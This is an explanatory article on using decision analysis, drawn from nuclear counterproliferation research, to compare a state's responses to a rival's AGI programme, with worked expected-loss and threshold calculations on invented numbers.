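# Decision frameworks for responding to a rival state's AI programme

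## What does the state have to decide?

Governments have considered for decades how to respond to a rival's weapons programme, and some of their advisers now ask the same question about a rival's work on artificial intelligence. They worry mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them, though definitions of both vary. A state can prepare for the rival's success, speed up its own work, negotiate, restrict exports, sabotage the rival's programme or attack it. It has to choose without knowing how far the rival has got or what the rival would do with a powerful system.

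Decision analysis is a method for choices of this kind. The analyst compares the options by their possible outcomes, how probable each outcome is and how bad it would be. Writing down the probabilities lets other people dispute them, though it doesn't make them any less uncertain. The method grew out of statistics and the study of business decisions, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear weapons programmes. In the writing on AI, the state choosing a response is usually the United States and the rival is usually China, but China faces the same problem in responding to the US programme.

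Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, set out the American version in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He takes no view on whether or when AGI will arrive, but assumes for the analysis that it is imminent or already exists. He describes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. The choice changes as the phases progress. While both are still pursuing AGI, a worried state has time and every option open. When its rival is on the cusp, the state has little time and still lacks complete evidence. Once the rival has AGI, the state is too late to prevent it and can only copy the system, defend against it or coerce its owner.

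Stokes warns that AGI may emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable". These are separate problems. If capability grows by degrees, there is no clear threshold to trigger a policy of intervening "on the cusp", and better spying cannot fix that. If a sharp threshold does exist but outsiders cannot tell when a programme reaches it, better spying might help. Stokes recommends that Washington build a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of leading systems. He also wants officials to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI.

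Stokes's passages on force drew most of the attention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him saying that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that such cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation because, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian-language *Съветник на Обама*, states already partly accept them as normal practice below the threshold of war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling kinetic attack, meaning missiles and bombs, the "final option" and the one with the most escalation risk, and he grants that it would cross a line that the two countries have never crossed. The TechRadar headline turns this into advice to bomb, but the recommendations in the report's summary go no further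 than the exercise.

Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, answered that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that both countries are nuclear powers, and that CNAS is close enough to official Washington for such ideas to become policy. It also warned that once a state can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, no country's are safe. An angry newspaper article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do after a strike, but it is better evidence that Chinese readers have already heard the option discussed, so Chinese planners can prepare for it.

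Global Times also accuses the report of floating a "preemptive strike", and CNAS (2025), in an earlier commentary, describes proposals for "military preemption" to make sure that nobody can build AGI. By the usual definitions, both use the wrong word. A pre-emptive attack answers an assault thought to be imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power. Bombing data centres so that a rival never finishes a system is preventive. (If the rival had the system and was about to use it against the deciding state's power grid, a strike would be pre-emptive.) International lawyers are far readier to excuse pre-emption, but the distinction also matters for the analysis. A preventive attack rests on an estimate of danger months or years away, so other measures still have time to work. States do sometimes attack on such estimates. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*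 points out that great powers afraid of subjugation have at times started preventive wars, and applies the point to either the United States or China.

### Who would be deciding about whom

The United States currently leads, although Stokes casts it as the laggard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, measures the American lead in frontier models in months. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 topped the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, with 58 points, according to the company's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported Xiaomi's figure for its own best model as 46.3, just above two other Chinese systems. The best American model therefore leads the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, by about twelve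 points. Index points do not convert into months, the Chinese figure comes from the developer, and neither figure covers models that developers have kept to themselves.

China also trails in compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, attributes the deficit to American export controls. In it, two CNAS analysts warn that the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China puts the American advantage at risk.

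On today's figures, China faces a stronger programme. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, but adds that the logic holds for any pair of rivals. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes President Trump on the race for AI: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A planner in Beijing who believed him would have reason to be afraid, and would have the same motive that Stokes attributes to Washington.

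The leading state has decisions to make too. Washington restricts exports to China to keep it behind, and Stokes's scenario depends on a "surprise technological breakthrough" there. When the lead is only months, one such breakthrough or one large theft could reverse the positions, so each state has reason to plan for both leading and following. Swapping the two states' names is also a decent test of any argument for force. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for its own preservation. Anyone who accepts the argument for Washington but rejects it for Beijing needs a separate reason, such as a claim about which government would use AGI worse.

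There is also some doubt about whether China is racing to build AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and settles on a "messy" mix of them, in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policy. An American measure meant to counter a Chinese race to AGI could therefore hit a programme with other aims, and could also help to start such a race.

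### Six responses

Nearly every proposed response falls under one of six headings, which serve four purposes. Delay sets the rival's programme back. Denial stops the rival from getting a capability, or a necessary input, at all. Deterrence uses a threat to change what the rival chooses to do. Adaptation leaves the rival's programme alone and reduces the harm its success could do.

| Response | Main purpose | Can the deciding state undo it? | Can the rival see it? |
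|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only | Adaptation | Yes, apart from the money | In part |
| Speed up one's own programme | Adaptation, sometimes deterrence | Spending can stop; the rival's reaction may not | Data centres and released models, yes; internal work, mostly no |
| Negotiate | Delay or denial by consent | Yes, though nobody can take back what inspectors have learned | Yes |
| Restrict exports or impose sanctions | Delay; denial of particular inputs | The rule, yes; the substitutes that the rival has built, no | Yes |
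| Interdict | Delay; deterrence if threatened | The campaign can stop; the damage stays | The effects often, the culprit less often |
| Attack | Delay or denial; deterrence if threatened | No | Yes |

Preparing is the baseline for judging the other five, and it requires action. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient instead of pursuing an all-out race. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when a state whose nuclear force could survive a first strike had less reason to fire first. The hope is that a state able to absorb a rival's AI breakthrough will similarly have less need to prevent it. Stokes's proposal for programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society is also a form of preparation.

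A state can speed up its own programme by copying its rival's. Stokes recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would let the US catch up while leaving the Chinese system intact. According to CNAS, Chinese developers already do something similar through "adversarial distillation", in which they gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities. The largest proposals for speeding up are for an AGI "Manhattan Project", named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Their weakness is that the rival sees the acceleration and may match it. If the danger is that someone loses control of a powerful system, a faster programme at home adds to that danger directly.

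In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, and to a deal if the two sides could find adequate means of verification. He said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Stokes notes that US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

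A government can lift export controls with a signature, which makes them look like the most reversible of the coercive measures, but how much of their effect it can undo depends on what the rival did in the meantime and which goods the controls cover. In a commentary that *Sharper* summarises, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie distinguish withholding chips, which limits what China can acquire today, from withholding the machines that make them, which limits what it can produce for years. Withholding the machines has the larger effect, and it gives China more reason to build its own. China can also restrict trade, but it has no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips.

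Interdiction means using seizure, sabotage, cyberattack or other means short of open attack to stop a programme's inputs or work. How visible it should be depends on whether the aim is delay or deterrence. Sabotage that passes for an ordinary fault may delay the programme with little risk of reprisal, but it cannot deter a rival who never learns of it. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, so the threat has to be plain even if the means stay secret.

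Open attacks on data centres have a precedent. In March 2026, three days into the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and cutting power. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The strikes show that a state will attack such sites in wartime, but they are poor evidence about a peacetime strike on a nuclear power. Because the sites were commercial cloud facilities, the strikes are also poor evidence of how far bombing would set back the training of a model. Where a model is held also stops mattering once its developer has released it openly, as Chinese firms often do, because copies are then widespread.

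A state can combine these responses, and usually will. Stokes's list includes diplomatic channels, limits on American technology for China, and preparations for theft. Some responses can undermine others. For example, a sabotage campaign discovered during negotiations may end them. The order also matters, because talks are much harder to hold after an attack than before one.

### The parts of a decision analysis

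An analyst needs four things before comparing possible responses. The first is a list of the options, including combinations and staged choices such as "do this now, then look again in six months". People in a crisis tend to argue over two options, and they can't choose a third if nobody has listed it.

The state also faces uncertainties, which are facts that matter to its decision but that it does not know. These include whether the rival is trying to build AGI, how close it is, how long a given measure would delay it, and how it would respond to that measure. The analyst gives each possible answer a probability. Many of the answers depend on one another. An influence diagram, a graph of the decisions, uncertain facts and values, uses arrows to show what bears on what. One arrow might run from the rival's access to chips to its date of success, and another from the deciding state's choice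 to the chance of war.

A state's preferences are its judgements of how bad each outcome would be compared with the others. These judgements are easily confused with the factual question of what a rival's AGI would do to the balance of power. Trump's remark implies that it would settle everything. Stokes argues that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence, and that the conversion might fail. He names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance: economic growth, control of the information environment, military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. The state must also judge how much worse a war between nuclear powers would be than a decade in second place. That is a question of value, which no intelligence service can answer, and two advisers who agree on every probability may still recommend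 opposite things because they answer it differently.

With probabilities and losses in hand, the analyst can work out the expected loss of each option, which is the average loss with each outcome weighted by its probability:

expected loss of option *a* = Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) × *L*(*s*)

Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes, *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the state chooses *a*, and *L*(*s*) is the loss in that outcome, including any loss from the measure itself. The bar means that the probability depends on the state's choice, so the chance of war can be higher after a bombing than after an embargo. Given these probabilities and losses, the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

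The last part is information, meaning what the state knows now and what it could find out before choosing. The value of information is how much expected loss falls if the state can learn something first. Stokes's tracking system would be one way to get such information. Information has value in this sense only if it could change the choice. If a government would never bomb a nuclear power, whatever its spies reported, learning that the rival is on the cusp has no value for that decision, though it may have a lot for decisions about talks or defences.

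The analysis so far has only one party choosing and treats the rival as a source of uncertain events. In game theory the rival also chooses, based on its own preferences and its expectations about the deciding state. A decision analyst might put the chance that China would move its most important training runs to hidden sites at 30 per cent. A game theorist would ask what China gains by hiding them. That depends on whether China expects an attack, which in turn depends on American policy and what Americans publish about it. The deciding state therefore partly determines the probability it is trying to estimate. A plain probability may be enough for an option that the rival cannot see coming, but not for a threat, which works only through the rival's expectations. Dir.bg complains that Stokes does not think through how China would answer the bombing of its data centres. If that criticism is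 fair, Stokes has left out the step that connects the two methods, which is to work out how China would choose to respond before assigning probabilities to its responses.

Neither method guarantees a good result. A decision is good if it makes sense given what the state knew, could have found out and cared about at the time, even if it turns out badly. Suppose a government puts the risk of war from a strike at one in five, strikes, and no war follows. Peace was the likely result by its own estimate, so it is very little evidence of whether the risk was worth taking. After a successful strike, nobody could learn whether the rival would have reached AGI or what it would have done with it. Restraint is easier to check in one respect, because the rival's programme continues and the state eventually finds out where it led. A leader who expects the public to judge by outcomes might therefore prefer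 to strike, since nobody could prove that the strike was unnecessary.

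## How has decision analysis been applied to nuclear weapons programmes?

Few people try to calculate how best to stop a country from building nuclear weapons, because the problem looks too hard. Caswell (2010) attempted it in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Analysis of national strategies for combating the proliferation of nuclear weapons*. His advisers included Ronald Howard, who named decision analysis in the 1960s, and William Perry, a former US defence secretary. Caswell objected that the usual arguments focus on the latest event and leave out future uncertainty. He also objected that they omit detailed costs and benefits, which makes proposals hard to compare. Caswell, Howard and Paté-Cornell (2011) then published a model that puts a strategy's costs and consequences on one scale, in *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

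### Putting costs and consequences on one scale

The options in the thesis are military, diplomatic and economic measures against the other country's programme, and a strategy can mix them. Writers in this field often call all such measures "interdiction", including embargoes and air raids, which is a broader use of the term than the one above for AI.

According to the abstracts of the thesis and the paper, the decision in the influence diagram is the American strategy, and the uncertain facts concern the other country's intent (whether its leaders want a weapon) and its capability (how far its engineers have got). Arrows run to the leaders' choices from domestic politics, international pressure and threats to their security, because leaders respond to all three, and from those choices to the programme's progress. An American measure can affect either the choices or the progress. Sanctions,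 for example, might persuade a leader to stop, or they might only make a component harder to buy. An analyst has to estimate the two effects separately, because heavy pressure may make parts harder to get and also make the country want the weapon more.

The diagram ends in a quantity that Caswell and colleagues call disutility, which covers the cost of the strategy and the cost of its consequences. A calculation of this kind has the general form:

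best strategy = the *a* that minimises Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) × *D*(*c*(*a*) + *k*(*s*))

Here *c*(*a*) is the cost of carrying out strategy *a*, *k*(*s*) is the cost of outcome *s*, and the function *D* converts a total cost into a measure of how bad it is. If *D* leaves the total cost unchanged, the formula gives the expected loss, with the strategy's cost written separately. Analysts use a curved *D* when a state fears large losses more than in proportion to their size. For example, a certain cost of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 100 both average 10. If disutility grows with the square of the cost, the certain cost scores 100 and the gamble scores 1,000, so the state should accept a certain cost well above 10 to avoid the gamble.

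In the thesis, Caswell judged strategies by two results, their expected cost and the level of armed conflict they led to. Combining these into a single score produces a clear ranking, but somebody has to decide how many billions of dollars are as bad as a small war. Leaders who see both results can make that judgement themselves, but if they see only the combined score, they accept an analyst's judgement, perhaps without noticing.

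Both works use Iran as their main current example. According to the thesis abstract, the best American strategy against Iran combined military, diplomatic and economic measures. The abstract gives no probabilities or costs and doesn't describe the military measures, so the result supports combining measures but doesn't show whether the United States should bomb Iran. Caswell then varied the probabilities for Iran's leadership and the probability of an attack on the United States or its allies to see which strategies remained plausible. This sensitivity analysis is useful even to someone who distrusts every number in the model, because it shows which disagreements would change the choice. If the best strategy changed with the Iranian leader, for example, intelligence about the succession would help more than another estimate of how many centrifuges Iran had.

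### Estimating how far the programme has got

To compare strategies, the analyst needs some idea of when the other country will succeed. A companion paper, *Probabilistic Analysis of a Country's Program to Acquire Nuclear Weapons*, models Pakistan's programme as a semi-Markov decision process. In this kind of model, the programme moves between stages after uncertain lengths of time, and the people in charge can redirect it at each stage. The stages might be, for example, early research, building an enrichment plant, running the plant and having a finished weapon.

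In a semi-Markov model, the chance that a programme moves to its next state can depend on how long it has spent in its present one. In the simplest Markov model, that chance is the same every month. Suppose building a plant takes between two and six years, with every length in that range equally likely, so the average is four years. If the plant is still unfinished after three years, the total must be between three and six years, and the average remaining wait is eighteen months. The simple model would still put it at four years. A state using that model to decide whether sanctions have time to work could badly overestimate how long it has.

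The process is part of a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain facts linked by conditional probabilities, so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a country has finished its plant and started running it. They then learn that it has bought equipment useful mainly in a running plant. They judge that a country would make this purchase 80 per cent of the time if its plant were running, and 20 per cent of the time if it were still building. Out of 100 countries in this position, 24 would have a running plant and make the purchase, and 14 would still be building and make it. The purchase therefore raises the chance of a running plant to 24 out of 38, or 63 per cent, and brings the expected date of a first weapon closer. The chance that the leaders want a weapon may also rise, though by less if a civilian programme would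 have bought the same equipment.

The arithmetic is reliable, but the 80 and the 20 are judgements. If they had been 60 and 40, the same purchase would have raised the estimate only to 39 per cent. *Development of a Bayesian Network to Monitor the Probability of Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Idaho National Laboratory, describes a network whose conditional probabilities come from theory and expert opinion. Users enter historical and current events to estimate how dangerous a country is and which factors make it so. An error in the experts' original judgements would affect every later update.

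Caswell tested his framework on the histories of South Africa, which built a small arsenal and then dismantled it, and Pakistan, which continued its programme and tested its weapons in 1998. He concluded that the framework can represent different programmes accurately. This gives some reassurance that it isn't built around a single story, but the test is fairly easy, because an analyst who already knows that South Africa gave up its weapons can choose inputs that produce that result. A harder test would be to publish forecasts for programmes whose outcomes are still unknown and score them later.

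### Two schemes for Iran

Other analysts worked on Iran with much simpler tools. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, set out a scheme for his government in *A Conceptual Framework and Decision Making Model for Israel about Iran* (Institute for National Security Studies, Tel Aviv, 2012). He intended it to help Israel avoid both extreme outcomes, an Iranian bomb and an Israeli attack. He lists five strategies to block or significantly delay an Iranian weapon: a negotiated agreement, crippling sanctions, covert action, a military strike and regime change. A sixth, containment and deterrence, accepts a nuclear Iran.

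Yadlin says that the five blocking strategies support one another. If so, it's a mistake to score each one separately and choose the best. Covert action that delays a programme by two years may look pointless alone, and so may sanctions that take two years to have an effect, but the two together could work. Five strategies allow 31 combinations, not counting the order in which they are used. In some combinations, one strategy undermines another. Pursuing regime change makes negotiation harder, because a government that thinks its enemies want to overthrow it has less reason to give up a weapon in return for their promises.

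Most of Yadlin's list carries over to AI, with containment and deterrence corresponding roughly to preparing for the rival's success. Regime change has no obvious counterpart in the American debate about China's AI programme. His list omits speeding up one's own programme, probably because Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons for decades and so would not need to race for them. Neither the United States nor China has AGI, so each can respond to the other by trying to develop it first.

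In Arms Control Wonk's *Statistical Diplomacy* (2013), Harry Halem, a final-year school pupil and intern at the arms-control blog, proposed a probability tree to help the P5+1 (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany) in their negotiations with Iran. In his example, a country has a 50 per cent chance of developing a technology with both civilian and military uses. If it does, it has a 75 per cent chance of building a weapon, so that path has a probability of 37.5 per cent. Paths on which it gets a weapon without the technology, for instance by buying one, add 5 per cent, for a total of 42.5 per cent. The tree also works backwards. Given that the country has a weapon, the probability that it developed the technology is 37.5 divided by 42.5, or 88.2 per cent.

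Halem's tree for Iran has more branches. He took the probabilities from the writings and past actions of Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's president, and from other analysts' assessments. The overall chance of an Iranian weapon came out at 52.2 per cent, and he then calculated how it changed under various conditions:

| Condition | Chance of a weapon if true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Iran has a medical isotope programme, using uranium enriched to 20 per cent | 61.9% | 29.7% |
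| Iran has a commercial fuel cycle, using uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent | 60.2% | 24.6% |
| Iran has both (if false: neither) | 68.3% | 23.2% |
| Iran is sincere about a settlement without weapons | 33.1% | 71.3% |

Halem concluded that negotiators should concentrate on ending the isotope programme. Ending the fuel cycle too would lower the chance by only about six more percentage points, and Iran had long refused to give it up. The decimals imply more precision than the inputs justify. Halem more or less admits this, since he calls the estimates subjective and thinks they might be out by 10 per cent or more, but he argues that the changes between branches are still useful.

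Those changes have a problem that better estimates wouldn't fix. The table gives the chance of a weapon in cases where Iran has no isotope programme. A negotiator needs the chance of a weapon if the P5+1 persuade Iran to end the programme, and the two can differ a lot, because a sincere Iran is more likely to give the programme up in the first place. Suppose the isotope programme had no effect whatever on whether Iran got a weapon. Suppose also that a sincere Iran would drop it half the time and an insincere Iran one time in ten. With Halem's 50/50 odds on sincerity, 30 cases in 100 would have no isotope programme, and Iran would be sincere in 25 of those 30. Using his own figures for sincere and insincere Iran, the chance of a weapon in those cases is 39.5 per cent. That is nearly 13 points below the overall figure, although ending the programme achieved nothing. (The invented part is how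 often each kind of Iran drops the programme; his spreadsheet may assume something else.)

An influence diagram guards against this error by showing the deciding state's own action separately from the facts it only observes. The same error could easily arise over AI. A rival may have few advanced chips because it isn't trying to build AGI. An analyst can then infer very little from its low chance of success about what would happen if export controls took chips away from a rival that is trying to build it.

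### Choosing which task to delay

None of these models covers the work inside a programme in detail. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) treats a weapons programme as a large engineering project made of tasks, some of which cannot start until others are finished. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the earliest date the project can finish. A task off that path has slack, meaning it can run late by some amount without delaying the whole project.

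When Brown and colleagues put the problem to military planners, the planners usually assumed that the best targets were the critical tasks that would suffer the longest delays. A small example in the paper shows why that can be wrong. Five critical tasks take four weeks each, and the interdictor, the side trying to slow the project, can delay any one of them by two weeks. A sixth task takes twelve weeks and has two weeks of slack, and the interdictor can delay it by six. For a single target:

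delay to the project = delay to the task − slack in the task

Delaying a task by less than its slack does not delay the project. Delaying the sixth task, which was not on the critical path, sets the project back four weeks, compared with two for a critical task. Delays also don't simply add up, because once the sixth task is running late, the tasks alongside it have four weeks to spare, and a two-week delay to one of them does not set the project back any further.

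The full model lets the other side respond. The interdictor has a limited budget of money, military action and diplomatic goodwill, and chooses a set of delays *x*. The proliferator, the state trying to build the weapon, sees what has happened and chooses a new plan *y*. It can put extra resources into some tasks to finish them sooner, or switch to another way of enriching uranium. If *T* is the finishing time, the interdictor solves:

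max over *x* of ( min over *y* of *T*(*x*, *y*) )

The interdictor looks for the set of delays that makes the project finish as late as possible, given that the proliferator will then respond as well as it can. Brown and colleagues tested this on a published case with three possible enrichment technologies. One task common to all three was a weak point at every level of interdiction effort. The proliferator would still need that task if it switched technologies, so measures against it would keep working when others stopped.

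They made simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed delay for each task and interdiction before the project begins. They describe the result as conservative, since a real interdictor could hold some effort back, watch the response and act again. That holds if the proliferator's resources stay fixed, but a government under attack might double its budget, and the real delay could then be shorter than the model's. The objective also includes only time. Diplomatic damage appears as a limit on the interdictor's actions, and retaliatory war isn't included as an outcome. A planner could use this model to estimate how much delay each option would cause, but would need something like the Stanford model to decide whether the delay is worth the consequences.

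### When the adversary adapts

Much of the mathematics in this field comes from engineering. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces probabilistic risk assessment, a standard way of combining the chances of many separate failures, to studies of nuclear power plants in the 1970s. Unlike a pump in a power plant, a government can choose how to respond to sanctions, and it can look for the response that its opponent thought least likely. The same difficulty arises in estimating the chance that China would hide its training runs, as discussed earlier.

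The objection is a good one, but it does not rule out every probability about an adversary. Whether Iran's leaders were sincere in October 2013 was a fact about their intentions that foreign negotiators didn't know, and it was reasonable to express that uncertainty as a probability. A fixed probability is a problem when the rival's behaviour depends on what the deciding state does. Halem set the chance of Iranian sincerity at 50 per cent throughout his tree. A better offer might have made a settlement more attractive to Iran and a threat might have made it less so, or the reverse, but his tree has no branch for either effect.

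Adversarial risk analysis addresses this problem by having the analyst work through the decision from the rival's side before choosing for the deciding state. For each measure the state might take, the analyst lists the rival's possible replies and judges which one the rival would prefer. Because nobody knows exactly what the rival wants or believes, the analyst repeats the exercise for many plausible versions of the rival. If 600 versions out of 1,000 would respond to an embargo by hiding their programme, the analyst puts the probability of hiding, given an embargo, at 60 per cent and uses that figure in the ordinary calculation of expected loss. Unlike the fixed probability, this figure can change with the measure the state takes. The method also differs from much of game theory in that it doesn't assume the two sides know each other's preferences.

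Caswell and colleagues clearly had this problem in mind, since their paper lists "adversary analysis" among its keywords and cites a 2009 article that set out the adversarial method. The method still requires a lot of guesswork. The deciding state and its rival are each trying to predict the other, so the analyst has to choose how many rounds of prediction to model. The National Academies think the approach might suit cases with few actors whose goals, capabilities and ways of deciding are fairly well understood, such as a North Korean nuclear threat to the United States. They add that analysts have not used it directly in many complex settings. A contest between the United States and China over AI involves few governments but many companies, and specialists disagree about Beijing's goals.

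Other researchers have modelled how both sides react over time. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *Games, Risks, and Analytics*, compares the Stanford counterproliferation work with three other models, including a simulation in which a government and a terrorist group take turns. She argues that such models can keep leaders from focusing too much on the short term and from underestimating how much events depend on one another. Elmore (2014), in *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework for Addressing Intelligence Adaptive Nuclear Nonproliferation Analysis*, built a simulation in which some participants seek weapons, some try to uncover and obstruct them, and most are neutral, though a few of the neutral ones can supply what a weapons programme needs. The defenders have limited resources and use what they learn about one part of a programme to decide where to look next. Elmore ran the simulation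 on past programmes, including those of France, South Africa, Iraq and Sweden, but claims only "some validation" for it. Making the behaviour more realistic requires more rules, and the historical record is too thin to check them all.

The political scientists Bas and Coe use a much simpler bargaining model. One state can invest in nuclear weapons while another watches imperfectly. If they reach no deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Both states choose deliberately, but the timing of the programme's progress and of its discovery depends on chance. The result can be a surprise weapon or a mistaken preventive war, even when neither state has reasoned badly. Chance can therefore play a large part in a model of two calculating opponents, as long as it represents things that neither of them controls.

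### What an AI case lacks

These models depend on inputs drawn from decades of nuclear history. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, which describes a tool for estimating how long a state would need to build a weapon, lists three assumptions it calls simple: the state has decided to build one, the analyst knows the possible routes, and the analyst can estimate how long each activity takes. All three are in doubt for AGI. China may not have decided to build it. Nobody has built it, so nobody can list the necessary tasks or say which lie on the critical path. Developers know how long their current training runs take, but that may be a poor guide to how long the remaining steps will take.

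The nuclear models also had a clear endpoint. Brown and colleagues measure the time to a first small batch of weapons, which a country either has or does not have. AGI may have no such endpoint, as Stokes warned, and the stages below it are vague too. Halem could build his tree around uranium enriched to 3.5 and 20 per cent because enrichment is a physical quantity that inspectors can measure. AI developers can measure benchmark performance and compute, but neither marks an agreed point at which a civilian system becomes a strategic threat.

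The project model also relies on the fact that physical programmes can be set back. Brown and colleagues note that if someone destroys a piece of equipment, the proliferator may have to repeat a task it had already finished. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file. If its owner has kept a copy somewhere safe, destroying the computers that trained it does not undo the training, though it may slow development of the next model and limit how widely the owner can run the present one. Slack also matters for AI, because export controls delay a rival only to the extent that a lack of chips is holding it up, and an outsider who can't see the project plan may not know whether it is.

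Nuclear and AI programmes probably differ most in the evidence available about them. An analyst estimating how likely a country with a running enrichment plant is to make a certain purchase can look at the records of several countries that had one. No country has yet had a successful AGI programme, so an analyst watching for the last months before success would have to invent figures to replace the 80 and 20 per cent.

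## How are the options compared in numbers?

The example below uses invented numbers to compare the possible responses. It shows which estimates the choice depends on, but it can't show which response a real government should choose.

Suppose the rival has a probability *p* of reaching a decisive capability within two years if nobody stops it. A decisive capability here is one that gives its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. If the rival succeeds, the deciding state suffers a loss *L*. Each response has a cost *C*, which the state pays whether or not the rival would have succeeded, and removes a share *e* of the danger. Then:

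expected loss = *C* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × *L*

The cost covers money, damaged relations and the average loss from any retaliation. Preparing is the baseline and has a cost of zero because the state would do it under every option.

| Response | *C* | *e* | Expected loss at *p* = 0.10, *L* = 100 | *p* = 0.45, *L* = 100 | *p* = 0.60, *L* = 100 | *p* = 0.60, *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 60 | 120 |
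| Negotiate | 1 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 34.75 | 46 | 91 |
| Export controls | 3 | 0.30 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 | 87 |
| Interdict | 8 | 0.40 | 14 | 35 | 44 | 80 |
| Attack | 40 | 0.70 | 43 | 53.5 | 58 | 76 |

At *p* = 0.45 and *L* = 100, negotiation, export controls and interdiction are within half a point of one another, so a state loses very little by picking the wrong one of the three, but it loses 19 points by wrongly choosing to attack.

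### The threshold between two options

Take two options, *a* and *b*, where *b* costs more and removes more of the danger. They are equally good when their expected losses match:

*C*(*a*) + (1 − *e*(*a*)) × *pL* = *C*(*b*) + (1 − *e*(*b*)) × *pL*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold probability, above which the costlier option is the better one:

*p*\* = (*C*(*b*) − *C*(*a*)) / (*L* × (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)))

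With *L* = 100, preparing only is best up to *p* = 0.04, negotiation from there to 0.40, export controls from 0.40 to 0.50, and interdiction above that. Attack would be better than interdiction only if *p* were above 32/30, or about 1.07. No probability can be that high, so attack is never best. If the rival were certain to succeed, though, the expected loss would be only slightly higher with an attack (70) than with interdiction (68).

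Doctors use almost the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calculates how probable the disease must be to justify treatment. It multiplies the harm of the disease by the share of the risk that treatment removes, then divides the harm of the treatment by the result. That is the formula above with "do nothing" as option *a*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very likely, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A state would likewise want near certainty before launching an attack.

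Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. An analyst of AI could easily make a similar mistake with *p*, the probability if nobody acts. A forecast of China's progress normally assumes that current American export controls continue. If the analyst then multiplies that forecast by 0.70 to allow for export controls, the analyst counts their effect twice.

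### Disagreement about the stakes

If *L* doubles to 200 and everything else stays the same, the first three thresholds halve to 0.02, 0.20 and 0.25, and attack becomes the best option when *p* is above about 0.53. At *p* = 0.60, an adviser who estimates *L* at 100 would therefore choose interdiction, while one who estimates it at 200 would choose an attack, even if they agree on everything else.

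People who write about AI disagree widely about the stakes. Oscar Delaney of IAPS compares a nuclear war over AI, a negotiated slowdown and an American race to superintelligence. He thinks reasonable people can rank them differently, depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think developers are to work out how to control a superintelligence, and how much they would mind sharing the future with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make a preventive war less likely but also leave them careless about losing control of their own systems.

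For Beijing, *L* depends largely on what Washington would do with a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to mean the United States using such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. It argues that foreign governments may grow more worried about such an advantage, even though it is deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible. If they do, Washington can lower their *L*, and so make an attack on its own programme less attractive, by persuading them that it wouldn't trample other countries.

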